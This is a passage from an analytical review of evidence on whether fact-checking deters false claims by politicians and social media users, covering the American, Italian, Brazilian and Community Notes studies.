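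Legislators might still have responded if they overestimated the risk of being checked, and the letter may have encouraged that mistake. Those who read that a false claim might lead to coverage like that in the enclosed articles could have thought a check was likely, when it was actually rare. Such an effect might fade as legislators noticed how seldom PolitiFact checked anyone like them. Nyhan and Reifler argue instead that the letters would not have worked if the threat had not been real, and that the threat should become more vivid as fact-checking spreads. They also allow that politicians might become less sensitive to fact-checks if fact-checking became common.

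Local newspapers did not add much to the threat of being fact-checked. Graves, Nyhan and Reifler (2016), in *Why do journalists fact-check?*, found that PolitiFact affiliates had no effect on how much fact-checking other newspapers in their states did in 2012. In a 2014 field experiment, however, they increased fact-checking coverage with messages about its high status and its place among journalistic values. Researchers could therefore test deterrence more directly by encouraging randomly chosen newspapers to check more claims and then seeing whether local politicians changed what they claimed. This would change the actual chance of being checked, whereas the 2012 letters could change only what legislators believed about that chance.

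### A second experiment, on Twitter

A team led by the communication researcher Siyuan Ma later tested a similar warning on legislators (Ma, Bergan, Carnahan and colleagues, "Fact-checking as a deterrent?", *Human Communication Research*, 2022). They describe their study as a conceptual replication, meaning that they tested the same idea in a different setting with different measures. They based the warning on a recent partnership between local news outlets and fact-checking organizations, and assessed the accuracy of the legislators' Twitter posts around Donald Trump's first impeachment trial in early 2020. They found limited evidence that the warning made the posts more accurate, even among legislators in the media markets the partnership covered.

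This result weakens the case for deterrence, but it doesn't show that the 2012 finding was wrong. The simplest explanation for the difference is that chance made the original effect look larger than it was. When a first study has few events and barely reaches significance, a later one often finds a smaller effect or none. The two studies also differed in several ways that could have affected their results.

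Ma and colleagues assessed the accuracy of the posts themselves, which tests the deterrent hypothesis more directly than measuring public criticism does. If a warning mainly makes politicians avoid claims that reporters will pick up, criticism could fall while the accuracy of their tweets stays the same. Both results could then be correct, and the 2012 letters would have affected legislators' honesty less than the amount of public criticism they received.

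Legislators may also have more to gain from false claims on Twitter, and less to fear. According to PsyPost's *Sharing false information online boosts visibility for Republican legislators study finds*, researchers compared otherwise similar posts by state legislators in 2020 and 2021 and found that Republicans gained visibility from posting false information. The researchers noted that state legislators typically receive less fact-checking than national figures. In *Official yet questionable*, Tai, Buma and Desmarais examined more than 3.3 million tweets by state lawmakers from the same two years and found that Republicans shared about ten times as much misinformation as Democrats. If a minority of legislators post most of the false tweets, an average across all legislators could hide a change among that minority.

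The subject, impeachment, was also different. It divided Americans along party lines, and a legislator who repeated a party leader's false claim could expect supporters to approve. Voters might care more about a false statement on a local school budget. Fact-checkers also cannot rule on much of what politicians say about an impeachment because it is opinion, such as whether the president deserves to be removed.

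A warning based on a media partnership may also have been less threatening than one based on a PolitiFact affiliate. One such partnership, possibly the one that Ma and colleagues used, linked FactCheck.org with Hearst Television, whose 34 television and two radio stations reached 39 states. *FactCheck.org Partners with Hearst TV* (2019) describes an early broadcast, in October 2019, that covered claims by Trump and the Democratic congressman Adam Schiff about the impeachment inquiry. A state legislator who saw that broadcast might reasonably have concluded that the checkers were interested in more prominent people.

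The timing could also have mattered. Nyhan and Reifler mailed their letters in the last months of a campaign, when they expected politicians to be most sensitive to threats to their reputations. The impeachment trial took place about nine months before the next general election, at a time of year when many state legislatures are in session. Legislators who see each other every day can more easily discuss a warning, which could make the difference between the groups look smaller. By 2020 politicians had also lived with fact-checkers for longer, so they may have learned less from a reminder.

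Chance in the original study and the difference in outcome measures seem the most important of these explanations. The 2012 data were too limited to establish a large effect, and a measure of accuracy tests deterrence better than a measure of criticism. The other explanations are plausible, but the two studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which of those explanations mattered.

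### What a better test would need

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2012 experiment with the same letters and measures. If about 2.8 percent of legislators would face criticism without a letter, a repeat would need roughly 1,650 legislators in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halved risk with a two-sided test. The total of about 3,300 is nearly three times the original sample. Researchers could probably manage with fewer if they coded the legislators' own statements, because nearly every legislator makes public statements during a campaign but hardly any receive a PolitiFact rating. They could also count true, false and vague claims separately to find out what replaced the false ones.

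A field experiment in Brazil comes closer to the necessary size, with almost 3,000 participants, but it tests a different threat. In *Supply-Side Approaches to Misinformation*, Mello studies whether telling candidates about legal penalties for spreading falsehoods reduces the misinformation they endorse, and whether other messages can do the same. Under rules in force since 2024, a government body monitors candidates' online behavior and prosecutes offenders. A Brazilian candidate who is caught therefore faces a penalty even if voters don't care about the falsehood, whereas the American legislators mainly had to fear that a bad rating would damage their reputations.

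## Italian members of parliament after a published fact-check

Nyhan and Reifler warned politicians about fact-checkers and then counted public criticism. In Italy, Mattozzi and colleagues had a fact-checker publish verdicts, and they counted the politicians' false, true and uncheckable statements before and after. This makes their study the best field evidence so far on what replaces a false claim. But the fact-checker checked only ten politicians, and the evidence that false claims fell is much stronger than the evidence on what replaced them.

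### Fifty-five politicians and everything they said

The 55 politicians were prominent enough to appear on television news but were not party leaders or ministers. According to the 2022 version of the paper, Mattozzi and colleagues started from the communications regulator's monthly lists of the 20 politicians with the most airtime on each news program. They removed holders of key offices, the top and bottom tenth by airtime, and anyone without an active Twitter account. Pagella Politica is effectively the only organization that checks Italian politicians of this rank, and it would have been very unlikely to agree not to check a prime minister for the length of the study.

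The study ran for 16 weeks, from March 22 to July 11, 2021. One new fact-check appeared each Monday for ten weeks, with three weeks of observation before and after. For each check, Pagella Politica named the politician's account in two tweets, so the politician would almost certainly find out. Unlike the American letters, these tweets contained no moral appeal and no hint that researchers were watching.

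The researchers collected every statement by the 55 politicians that Italy's four main news agencies reported, including statements on social media. A computer program picked out those that looked verifiable, after training on 12,070 statements that Pagella Politica had sorted by hand. Pagella Politica's staff then confirmed the selection and identified the incorrect statements.

In tests, the program found only 61 percent of the verifiable statements, so the study undercounts both true and false claims. This has little effect on the comparison if the program misses the same share before and after a fact-check. But the program identifies verifiable statements by their wording, so a politician who kept making a false claim in less typical words could seem to have stopped.

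### Comparing a politician with unchecked colleagues

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a politician makes three false claims per week before a fact-check and one per week afterwards, while the average for unchecked colleagues falls from 2 to 1.5 over the same period. The politician's count fell by 2 and the colleagues' by 0.5, so the estimated effect of the check is a reduction of 1.5 false claims per week. Lasting differences between politicians do not affect the estimate, and neither do events that affect everyone equally, such as a quiet week in parliament. The method assumes that without the check, the politician's count would have changed by as much as the colleagues' did.

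The fact-checks came in ten different weeks. A politician checked in April might still be reacting in June, and so would be a poor comparison for one checked that month. The researchers therefore made ten comparisons, each between one checked politician and the colleagues whom Pagella Politica had not yet checked or never checked. They then combined the ten datasets to estimate a single average effect. The combined dataset has 8,035 rows, but most are copies, since 55 politicians over 16 weeks yield only 880 weekly records.

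### Fewer false claims, and perhaps fewer claims of every kind

The table shows the ten fact-checked politicians' weekly averages in the first three weeks and the estimated effect of a fact-check. The intervals are based on the paper's standard errors.

| Statements per week | Average at the start | Estimated change | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.67 | −0.38 | −0.66 to −0.09 |
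| Correct | 1.07 | −0.04 | −0.60 to +0.52 |
| All verifiable | 1.73 | −0.42 | −1.17 to +0.34 |
| All statements | 52.2 | −6.5 | −13.1 to +0.1 |

After a published fact-check, politicians' incorrect statements fell by more than half, from about two every three weeks to fewer than one in the same period. The share of weeks with at least one incorrect statement fell by 23 percentage points, from 33 percent to about 10 percent. The estimated weekly effect stays negative for up to eight weeks after a fact-check.

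The result for correct statements is much less certain. In the abstract of the 2024 version, Mattozzi and colleagues state that fact-checking "neither increases nor displaces correct statements", and they repeat this in 2026. The best estimate is close to zero, but the interval runs from a loss of more than half of all correct statements to a gain of almost half. The politicians could have replaced every missing false claim with a true one, which would add 0.38 correct statements a week, or dropped a true claim for each false one, and either result would fall within the interval.

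The total number of statements fell by about an eighth, which is just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level. The share of weeks in which the politicians made at least one statement did not change, so they didn't stop making statements altogether.

### The evidence for vagueness

The claim that the politicians became vaguer has the weakest support of the main findings. No one graded how vague any statement was. Mattozzi and colleagues infer vagueness from a fall in the number of verifiable statements and a rise in the unverifiable share of what politicians said. The share of weeks with any verifiable statement fell 15 percentage points, from 63 percent, but a drop that large would occur by chance slightly more than one time in ten.

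The ten politicians also made fewer unverifiable statements. They made about 50.4 a week at the start, and the estimates imply about 44.3 after a check. Based on these averages, unverifiable statements rose only from 96.7 to 97.1 percent of all statements. These figures suggest that, on average, the politicians responded mainly by saying less rather than by switching to vague claims.

The politicians could still have replaced some false claims with vague ones. If they had done so for every false claim they stopped making, they would have added 0.38 vague statements to a weekly total of about 50. The standard error on that total is 3.4, about nine times as large, so a count of all statements could not detect the change.

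An unverifiable statement can still be specific. In slides from 2023, Mattozzi and colleagues give two statements that Riccardo Molinari of the Lega party made on the same day. He said that Italy had lost almost a million jobs in a year, which a checker can compare with official figures. He also said that abolishing the contributions companies pay for new workers could help growth and ease unemployment. That is a fairly specific proposal with a prediction attached, but Mattozzi and colleagues put it in the same category as empty rhetoric. A politician who moved from the first kind of statement to the second would be arguing about policy, which might not be evasion.

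A direct measure would require people to grade how specific statements are, without knowing who made them or whether they came before or after a check, and to match the statements by subject. If Fabio Rampelli had stopped saying that the Alitalia brand was worth a billion euros and started calling it priceless, that would be substitution, whereas it would be silence if he had stopped talking about Alitalia and made his usual number of vague remarks about Covid. The analysis of statement topics that Mattozzi and colleagues listed among their planned outcomes in the trial registry could provide part of this evidence. They now call for reliable measures of ambiguity for individual politicians.

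### Would the politicians have improved anyway?

A politician entered the weekly draw only after making an incorrect statement. Most of the 55 made none in most weeks, so regression to the mean would usually lead to fewer incorrect statements in the weeks after a draw even if Pagella Politica had published nothing.

In the 2022 version, the estimated falls for some of the smaller groups were larger than their starting rates. The three checked politicians who represented single-member districts had averaged 0.11 incorrect statements a week in the first three weeks, but their estimated fall was 0.28. The one checked politician from outside the populist parties had made none in those weeks, but the estimated fall was 0.07. This is probably because the estimates also use later weeks before the check, including the bad week that put each politician in the draw.

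To find out how much of the main result comes from regression to the mean, Mattozzi and colleagues ran a placebo test. For each week, they pretended that Pagella Politica had checked a different politician from that week's draw, and then estimated the effect of this imaginary check. They did this 1,100 times with different combinations of politicians. The imaginary checks also appeared to reduce incorrect statements, so regression to the mean explains part of the result. But their average effect was less than half that of the real checks, and none of the 1,100 estimates was as large as the real one.

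The researchers also compared the checked politicians with others who had been in the same draw. This reduces the estimated fall from 0.38 to 0.27 incorrect statements a week, or about 40 percent of the starting average. The smaller estimate seems better because everyone in the comparison had just made incorrect statements. It is less certain when the analysis leaves out politicians outside the draw, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10.

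Even this comparison may not remove the problem completely. According to the 2023 slides, the ten checked politicians made an incorrect statement in 28 percent of all weeks, compared with 10 percent for the 18 unchecked politicians who made at least one. The design partly explains this difference, because someone who makes false claims every week enters the draw every week and is more likely to be picked eventually. In the registry, the researchers describe drawing from the list of incorrect statements, which would make such people even more likely to be picked, but in the paper they say they drew a politician first to avoid this.

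One checked politician may also have had a worse week than any of the placebo politicians. The averages and standard deviations in the paper imply that the ten checked politicians made 20 incorrect statements in the first three weeks, and that one of them made seven of those in a single week. Depending on when Pagella Politica checked that politician, this one week could account for between 0.06 and 0.23 of the total fall of 0.38.

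The difference in starting rates is another problem. Just before the checks began, the ten averaged 0.60 incorrect statements and the other 45 averaged 0.07. If the summer had been calmer and everyone's false claims had halved, the ten would have dropped by 0.30 and the others by less than 0.04, and the difference would have been counted as an effect of fact-checking. A version of the analysis that compares proportional changes avoids this problem and gives a fall of 59 percent, although the confidence interval runs from 11 to 81 percent.

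Together, these tests make it likely that a published fact-check reduced false claims. The size of the reduction is much less certain, because with only ten politicians, one person's unusual month can noticeably change the average.

### The pilot and the observational sample

The researchers had already tried the design in a pilot with 69 politicians between September and November 2020, with checks spread over five weeks. Incorrect statements fell by 0.40 a week from an average of 0.47, a proportionally larger drop than in the main study. The pilot makes it less likely that the main result was due to chance.

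The pilot is less reassuring about true claims. According to slides by Mattozzi and colleagues, the weekly number of verifiable statements in the pilot fell by 0.80, from 1.87. Incorrect statements account for 0.40 of that drop, so correct ones must have fallen by about 0.40 too, from roughly 1.40. The checks would then have prevented about one true claim for every false one. This figure comes from subtracting two imprecise estimates from a small sample, but it is a further reason to doubt that checking leaves correct statements unaffected.

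In a third, observational sample, Pagella Politica chose which statements to check. It might have checked a politician during a heated dispute that was about to die down, in which case false claims would have fallen without the check. Mattozzi and colleagues report that the fall in incorrect statements and the changes in other statements are consistent across all three samples, which together cover 86 politicians and 56 weeks. Pagella Politica published a negative check on 20 of those politicians. At least 38 politicians must have been in both the main study and the pilot, because those samples of 55 and 69 add up to 124, which is 38 more than the total of 86.

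### Checked politicians and their colleagues

The advertisements about each check ran from Monday to Friday in the two postal districts around parliament, averaging about 19,800 impressions and 14,800 complete views a week. Because politicians in both groups work there, Mattozzi and colleagues interpret the difference between the groups as the effect of being checked, beyond the effect of knowing that checks happen. Nobody recorded which politicians saw the advertisements, so the two groups may have differed more in awareness than the researchers hoped.

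The study provides little evidence of how much the prospect of being checked restrains politicians, because if the advertisements made all 55 more careful, that improvement would cancel out of the comparison. In a footnote to the 2022 version, Mattozzi and colleagues suggest that their estimate might be a lower bound on the effect of having fact-checkers at all. That is possible for the politicians whom Pagella Politica checked, but it doesn't follow for politicians in general. A public verdict may strongly affect the politician it names even if the small chance of receiving one hardly affects the others.

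If fact-checking one politician deterred others, that politician's closest colleagues should have become more careful. The researchers tested this by excluding the checked politician from the analysis and treating party colleagues as if they had been checked. They found no change among members of the same party, members of the same party in the same chamber, or members of the same parliamentary commission.

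The party results don't rule out a large fall in false claims, however. These colleagues made only about 0.06 incorrect statements a week to begin with, and the confidence interval for members of the same party extends to a fall of 0.05, which would be most of them. The result for commission colleagues is more informative, since its interval excludes a fall of more than about a fifth. If news of a check made other politicians fear one, it should deter those who work on the same subjects, and this result suggests it does not.

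### Why the checked politicians responded

All 55 politicians faced some risk of a check, so Mattozzi and colleagues had to explain why the ten changed more than the rest. They consider four explanations: greater awareness of fact-checkers, honest mistakes, a higher estimate of the chance of another check, and consequences that worsen with each bad verdict. They favor the last explanation. Their evidence comes mostly from splitting the ten politicians into smaller groups. The table shows the main splits in the 2022 version, with the number of politicians behind each estimate.

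| Checked politicians | Number | Incorrect statements per week at the start | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked at some time before the study | 7 | 0.86 | −0.47 |
| Never checked before | 3 | 0.22 | −0.13 |
| From single-member districts | 3 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| From multi-member districts | 7 | 0.90 | −0.41 |
| Verdict of half false | 4 | not given separately | −0.16 |
| Verdict of mostly false | 5 | not given separately | −0.50 |
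| Verdict of utterly false | 1 | not given separately | −0.54 |

Politicians responded less than others when the video advertisements about them got the most clicks, but somewhat more when the advertisements appeared most often. Their response did not consistently increase with attention to the advertisements, which is fair evidence that the advertising did not drive the result. The threat could still have felt more vivid in some cases, because a tweet that names a politician is harder to ignore than a video about somebody else.

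A politician who had made an honest mistake about a figure might take more care after a check. The researchers object that such a politician should then make more correct statements, and that politicians with a recent bad verdict responded at least as strongly, though they had already had a chance to learn. The first objection is weak because the estimate for correct statements is very imprecise, and because a politician could learn that one figure is wrong and stop using it without changing anything else. The 2023 slides quote Michael Dobbs, who founded the Washington Post's fact-checking column, recalling that candidates stopped repeating a falsehood in perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the cases he checked. The weekly counts do not separate repeated claims from new ones, so some of the fall may come from politicians dropping a single talking point.

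**A higher estimate of the risk.** Politicians who have been checked may conclude that checks are more likely than they had thought. Mattozzi and colleagues find this implausible because Pagella Politica seldom returns to politicians of this rank. Before the study, 31 of the 55 had received a negative check, only 11 had received more than one, and the median gap between checks was 98 days. But politicians would need to know these figures to be reassured by them, and 20 of the 31 had never received a second negative check. A first check could reasonably persuade them that Pagella Politica was paying attention to them.

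In 2022 the researchers added that politicians new to fact-checking should revise their estimates most, whereas those who had been checked before responded more. This difference proves little, because the table shows that the three newcomers had made only two incorrect statements between them in the first three weeks. Relative to their starting levels, false claims fell by about 60 percent among the newcomers and 54 percent among the other seven.

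Penalties that rise with each bad verdict can explain why the ten changed more than colleagues who faced the same risk, even if nobody's estimate of that risk changed. Suppose a politician gains 1 from a false claim, loses 20 from a first bad verdict and loses 60 from a second. By the simple rule, a politician with a clean record stops lying when the chance of a check passes 5 percent, but one who already has a bad verdict stops at 1.7 percent. At a risk of 3 percent, only the politician with the bad verdict is deterred.

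The direct evidence for this is that politicians with a negative check in the previous year cut their incorrect statements by 0.36 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.22 for the rest. Only two of the ten had such a check. Those two made eight incorrect statements in the first three weeks, and the published figures imply that one of them made seven of these in the single week described above. A return to normal after that week would produce the same pattern as if further negative checks had become more damaging.

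Research on voters offers some indirect support for the idea that a second bad rating harms a politician more than the first. *Counting the Pinocchios* (Agadjanian, Bakhru and colleagues, 2019) found in survey experiments that a summary of a politician's ratings hurt the politician's image more than a single bad rating did. But that would also be true if every bad rating did the same amount of harm.

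It is also unclear who would punish politicians for a false claim. Pagella Politica had about 55,000 followers on Instagram and fewer on other networks when the 2022 version appeared, too few to change many votes directly. Only three of the politicians came from single-member districts, where they depend more on local voters. They responded more strongly than the others relative to the normal variation in their statements, but less in absolute numbers. The researchers therefore think politicians also worry about promotion within the party, a later job in business, or their own self-image.

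In 2022 the researchers also suggested that a bad verdict reminds politicians that lying is wrong, since harsher verdicts had larger effects. The estimate for the harshest verdict looks very precise, with a standard error of 0.016, but only one politician received that verdict, so it cannot show how much responses vary between politicians.

Only some of these explanations involve deterrence. Politicians who think another check is likelier, or would hurt more, are responding to the prospect of checking, while those who learned a fact or felt ashamed would respond the same way even if they were certain that nobody would check them again. The data fit all of these explanations about equally well, and all may be partly true. Sergei Guriev, an economist who discussed the study by Mattozzi and colleagues at a policy forum in 2023, called it very convincing but found its treatment of mechanisms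 confusing. He recommended a structural model, which would specify what politicians want and believe and then estimate those quantities from the data. It could also predict the effect of more frequent checks. With only ten checked politicians, though, its estimates would depend heavily on its assumptions.

Guriev also doubted the estimates of how long the effect lasts, because their standard errors seemed too small. He suggested looking for spillovers among politicians who work on similar issues, and the 2026 version partly does this with its test on commission colleagues.

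### Whether the public gains

In 2022 Mattozzi and colleagues called the overall effect on welfare ambiguous, because politicians made fewer false claims but were also less likely to say anything checkable. By 2026 they were more optimistic, arguing that the change is probably beneficial as long as unverifiable statements persuade voters less than verifiable ones do. But they also point out that voters can hold politicians to account only if politicians keep making testable claims.

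Their condition is reasonable, but the study contains no data on voters. The Munich experiment with vague senders gives some reason for concern, since many receivers took vague messages too favorably. The condition also applies only to politicians who turn to vague claims. If most of them simply said less, the effect on voters depends on the value of the statements they dropped. Losing six uncheckable remarks a week out of 50 seems a minor loss if there are fewer falsehoods, but losing a true claim for every false one, as may have happened in the pilot, would be a considerable loss.

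Guriev asked whether the effect would last once politicians had read the paper. They would learn that Pagella Politica rarely checks the same mid-rank politician twice in quick succession, which should make a first check less frightening. They would also learn that they can avoid scrutiny by making unverifiable statements, like the health minister's vague remark about patients getting care sooner.

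## What politicians and social media users do under ordinary checking

In the American and Italian experiments, researchers decided who got a warning or a check. Fact-checkers ordinarily choose whom to check themselves, which makes it easy to draw the wrong conclusion from what speakers do afterwards.

Fact-checking can prevent most false claims and still look useless to someone who watches politics only after the fact-checkers have arrived. Suppose that 100 politicians are each considering one false claim, and 60 would drop it if they thought a checker might be listening. Without fact-checkers the public hears 100 false claims, and with them it hears 40. The observer sees only those 40, all from politicians who don't mind being checked and will probably repeat their claims even after a checker finds them false.

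Checkers' choices can also make fact-checking look more or less effective than it is. If they pick politicians in an unusually bad week, false claims will tend to fall afterwards anyway, as happened with the imaginary checks in Italy. But if they keep returning to the people who say the most false things, the most heavily checked speakers will also be the least accurate, and checking will seem to encourage false claims. Volunteers make similar choices on X, formerly Twitter, where users write Community Notes, corrections that appear beneath other people's posts. *Request a Note* (2025) examined posts that users had asked the most successful note writers to look at, and found that the odds of a note were 63 percent higher if a language model had rated the post misleading. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the program's first four years,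 volunteers are also more likely to write notes on authors whom others have often checked.

### Politicians who drop a claim

Poynter (2019), a journalism institute, says politicians often correct an error or drop the talking point when fact-checkers point it out. This is a general impression, like Michael Dobbs's recollection that candidates sometimes stopped repeating a falsehood he had checked. We can't tell from either why a claim disappeared, since politicians also drop lines that no longer get applause.

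Campaign staff would know the reason, but their accounts are hard to trust. Saying that a fact-check changed the speech means admitting the error, whereas the presidential pollster who said that fact-checkers would not dictate his side's campaign lost nothing by saying so. Fact-checkers also can't observe the most interesting cases, in which someone cuts a false line before the candidate delivers it.

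Members of Congress occasionally cite fact-checks in debate. The American Press Institute counted 80 citations of national fact-checks in congressional floor speeches and debates in 2013 and 2014, some to support the speaker's position and others to attack an opponent's. With 535 members, that is about one citation per member every 13 years. A citation can bring a bad verdict to people who would never have read it, which is one way a small fact-checking site could do a politician serious harm. But it happens so rarely on the floor that a member deciding whether to risk a false claim would have little reason to worry about it. Opponents may use verdicts more freely in campaigns.

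If politicians quote favorable verdicts in their own defense, those verdicts also give them a reason to make true claims that a checker can confirm. The simple rule leaves out this reward, which is probably small because checkers seldom publish favorable verdicts.

### A president who was checked constantly

The Washington Post's Fact Checker team tried to record every false or misleading claim Donald Trump made during his first term. Kessler, Rizzo and Kelly (2021), in *Trump’s false or misleading claims total 30,573 over 4 years*, reported 492 in the first 100 days and 503 on November 2, 2020 alone, the day before the election. HuffPost reported from the Post's analysis that the daily average rose each year, from 6 to 16 to 22 to 39.

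The Post's count of Trump's false or misleading claims rose while the checking was intense, as Min and Ederer's model of increased lying would predict. But it is a count, not a rate. On November 2 Trump was traveling from rally to rally, and a false line delivered at five rallies counts five times. Poynter (2024) notes that the total includes many repeated claims and that most entries were brief, without the detail of a full fact-check article. Nobody counted his true statements in the same way, so the figures can't show whether a larger share of what he said was false in 2020 than in 2017 or whether he was just talking more. Differences in how much each politician spoke may also partly explain why the Post recorded only 78 false or misleading claims in Joe Biden's first 100 days, about a sixth of Trump's number.

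The repeated claims are better evidence. In December 2018 the Post created a category, the Bottomless Pinocchio, for claims that it had rated three or four Pinocchios, the worst grades on its scale, and that a politician had made at least 20 times. According to Political Wire's *Bottomless Pinocchios* (2018), 14 of Trump's statements qualified immediately and no other current elected official had any. By the end of his term the number was 56, according to a Post passage later quoted by Media Matters, a liberal watchdog. A writer for CJR, a journalism review, called the new category an admission of defeat.

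Once the Post had rated a claim and was logging every repetition, the chance of another check, *p*, was close to 1. Under the simple rule, a speaker then repeats the claim if the gain from it exceeds the loss from exposure. If Trump knew of the ratings, his repetitions suggest that he thought the gain was larger for these claims, or that he believed them and disregarded the verdicts. Either way, more checking could hardly have helped. Glenn Kessler, who ran the column, told Poynter that he could remember only a few times when Trump dropped a claim after a fact-check, one of them about gross domestic product.

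The loss may be small partly because supporters side with the speaker. Twitter first attached a fact-check to Trump's tweets in May 2020, when he called mail-in ballots substantially fraudulent. *When Twitter fact-checks Trump's tweets, it polarizes Americans even more* (Kreps, Kriner and Christenson, 2020) reports a later survey of 1,003 American adults. Some read nothing, some read the tweet, some read the tweet with Twitter's "get the facts" link, and the rest also read the full fact-check. The tweet alone made Republicans more likely to believe that mail-ballot fraud was common. Adding the link or the full fact-check made Republicans even more likely to believe it and Democrats less likely.

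If that pattern were general, being exposed would help such a speaker among his own supporters, and no value of *p* would deter him. But this was one survey about one claim, and Kreps and colleagues asked what people believed about ballots, not whether they thought less of Trump. The 2020 study that Min and Ederer cite is more relevant. In it, fact-checks hardly changed how people meant to vote, so a speaker can lose little even when the audience accepts the correction.

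Like Trump, Biden repeated himself. AllSides' *WaPo Fact-Checker Gives Biden A ‘Bottomless Pinocchio’* records that Kessler later gave Biden the same rating. In the passage quoted by Media Matters, Kessler also complained that Biden had taken credit at least 30 times since June for cutting the budget deficit by $1.7 trillion. The deficit had fallen by that amount, but Kessler objected that Biden didn't deserve the credit because the deficit had increased compared with earlier projections. Biden thus kept leaving out this context after a prominent checker had objected, and he could answer that his number was right.

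These cases show that heavy checking isn't enough to stop false claims when the speaker expects little harm from a bad verdict. They are weak evidence about a state legislator or a mid-ranking Italian member of parliament, because one verdict makes up much more of what the public hears about them. They also can't show how many false claims Trump would have made if nobody had been counting.

Kessler took a buyout in July 2025 and the Post abandoned its Fact Checker column, according to Ryan's 2026 census. The census also found that more than 30 fact-checking projects stopped posting in 2025, while 10 started. Researchers could use such closures to test whether politicians become less accurate once the project that checked them is gone. The test would work best where no other checker covered the same politicians and the project closed because it ran out of money, since that has little to do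 with what local politicians were saying.

### Evidence and belief in political language

If checking drives politicians toward claims that nobody can check, their language might have changed as fact-checking spread. In *Computational analysis of US Congressional speeches*, Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2024) measured something related, how much speakers used the language of evidence rather than intuition, in 8 million speeches from 1879 to 2022. They compiled a list of 49 words typical of arguments from evidence, such as "fact" and "proof", and a list of 35 words typical of arguments from intuition, such as "guess" and "believe". A program measured how close each speech's vocabulary was to each list, based on which words tend to appear in similar contexts. A speech's score is its closeness to the evidence list minus its closeness to the intuition list.

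The score rose from the 1940s, peaked in the 1975–76 session and has fallen since, recently to its lowest level on record. Both parties' scores followed this pattern, although the Republicans' fell more steeply in 2021–22. The decline began about 30 years before PolitiFact did, so modern fact-checking cannot have started it.

Fact-checking could still have sped up or slowed the decline. A straight line accounts for 93 percent of the variation in the score between sessions after the peak, so a sharp change in the trend is unlikely, but fitting one line to the whole period does not test for a change around 2007. Aroyehun and colleagues suggest other causes. Television cameras came to the House in 1979 and the Senate in 1986, party leaders control who speaks on the floor, and polarization between the parties rose as the score fell.

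The score is also a poor measure of whether a claim can be checked. A checker could rate "I believe unemployment is 4 percent" in minutes, even though it contains a word from the intuition list. "The facts prove that our plan is best" sounds like evidence but gives a checker nothing specific to test. Aroyehun and colleagues say they aren't concerned with whether individual statements are true.

Jana Lasser and colleagues (2023) drew a similar distinction between "fact-speaking" and "belief-speaking" in tweets by members of Congress from 2011 to 2022. According to Aroyehun and colleagues' summary of that study, more belief-speaking was associated with links to lower-quality sources, particularly among Republicans. If fact-checkers were pushing politicians toward belief-speaking, that association would be a bad sign for the public. But all the tweets were posted after PolitiFact's launch, so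 there is no earlier period for comparison.

More recent work points to lasting differences between politicians. *Epistemic orientation predicts legislative effectiveness among members of the US Congress* (2026) reports that members use less evidence-based language on Twitter than on the floor, but that members who use more of it in one place also use more in the other. Ideologically extreme members use less of it on the floor. These differences look more like the result of members' habits or politics than a reaction to whoever is checking.

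A comparison across countries could be more informative. *Epistemic orientation in parliamentary discourse is associated with deliberative democracy* (2026) applies a version of the same score to 15 million passages from seven countries' parliaments between 1946 and 2025. Fact-checkers presumably reached those countries at different times, so researchers could look for a change after they arrived in each one. Nyhan and Reifler's objection that fact-checkers don't set up in places at random would still apply. Researchers would also need a different measure. Sorting the statements in decades of speeches into verifiable and unverifiable ones, using Mattozzi and colleagues' method, would come much closer to testing whether politicians became harder to check.

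### Ordinary users who see a fact-check or receive one

Ordinary social media users mostly pass on other people's claims, and they have no office to lose. But researchers can study them in far greater numbers than politicians, and can sometimes randomize what users see.

During the 2019 European election campaign, Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev showed French Facebook users false statements by a far-right populist party and asked whether they wanted to share them (*Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, 2022). A third of the participants also saw a fact-check, and another third could choose whether to view one. Beeder and Sørensen reproduced the results exactly from the original data on 2,537 people (*Replication Report*, 2023).

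| Outcome | No fact-check | Change if shown one | Change if offered one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to share the false statements | 16.1% | −5.0 points | −5.2 points |
| Clicked the button to share | 5.1% | −2.1 points | −2.6 points |

Henry and colleagues summarize the effect as a reduction of about 45 percent, which matches the drop in clicks. The wish to share fell less, by about a third. Using different statistical controls, Beeder and Sørensen found that the effects on the wish to share were about a fifth smaller but still significant.

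Offering people the fact-check reduced their intention to share the statement as much as showing it to them did, even though some who got the offer never looked at it. Those who didn't look were about 7 percentage points less likely to want to share than their background characteristics predicted, compared with 2.5 points for those who did. This comparison is unreliable because people chose for themselves whether to look. But reading the correction can't be the whole explanation, because offering it to a random third of participants had the full effect. People may have taken the offer as a sign that the statement was probably false, or it may have made them think about how they would appear to others if they shared it. The second would be a kind of deterrence, but the experiment can't separate the two.

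Being corrected in public after sharing something false, however, can slightly worsen what people share next. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, studied 2,000 Twitter users who had shared one of 11 false political stories. Automated accounts that looked like ordinary people replied politely that the story might not be true and linked to a debunking on Snopes. Over the next 24 hours, according to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, the quality of the news sources that the corrected users retweeted fell by about 1 percent. Their retweets also became slightly more partisan, and the language in them about 3 percent more toxic.

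The correction neither improved nor worsened the tweets that corrected users wrote themselves. These tweets matter more than retweets for the question of deterrence because they are closer to a politician's claims, though the penalty was mild, a single reply from a stranger. David Rand, one of the researchers, thinks that a public correction draws attention away from accuracy and toward social worries such as embarrassment. This would affect retweets most because people give them little thought. The effects were slightly larger when the correction seemed to come from someone of the same party, which is evidence against partisan anger as a simple explanation.

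### What authors do after a Community Note

X displays a Community Note only when volunteers who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) compared posts whose notes scored just above the cutoff for display with posts whose notes fell just short, which should otherwise be much alike. A displayed note raised the odds that the author would delete the post by 103 percent. If 10 in 100 posts would have been deleted anyway, about 18 in 100 would be deleted with a displayed note. *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* used the same method and also found that a displayed note made deletion more likely and faster. The University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* puts that study's increase at 32 percent, which would mean about 13 in 100 from the same starting point.

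*Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* attributes the deletions mainly to users' concern for their reputation and to social pressure. Users thus seem to dislike having a visible note on their posts, which is necessary for the notes to deter them. But they delete a post only after making the claim, and they may write another like it the next day.

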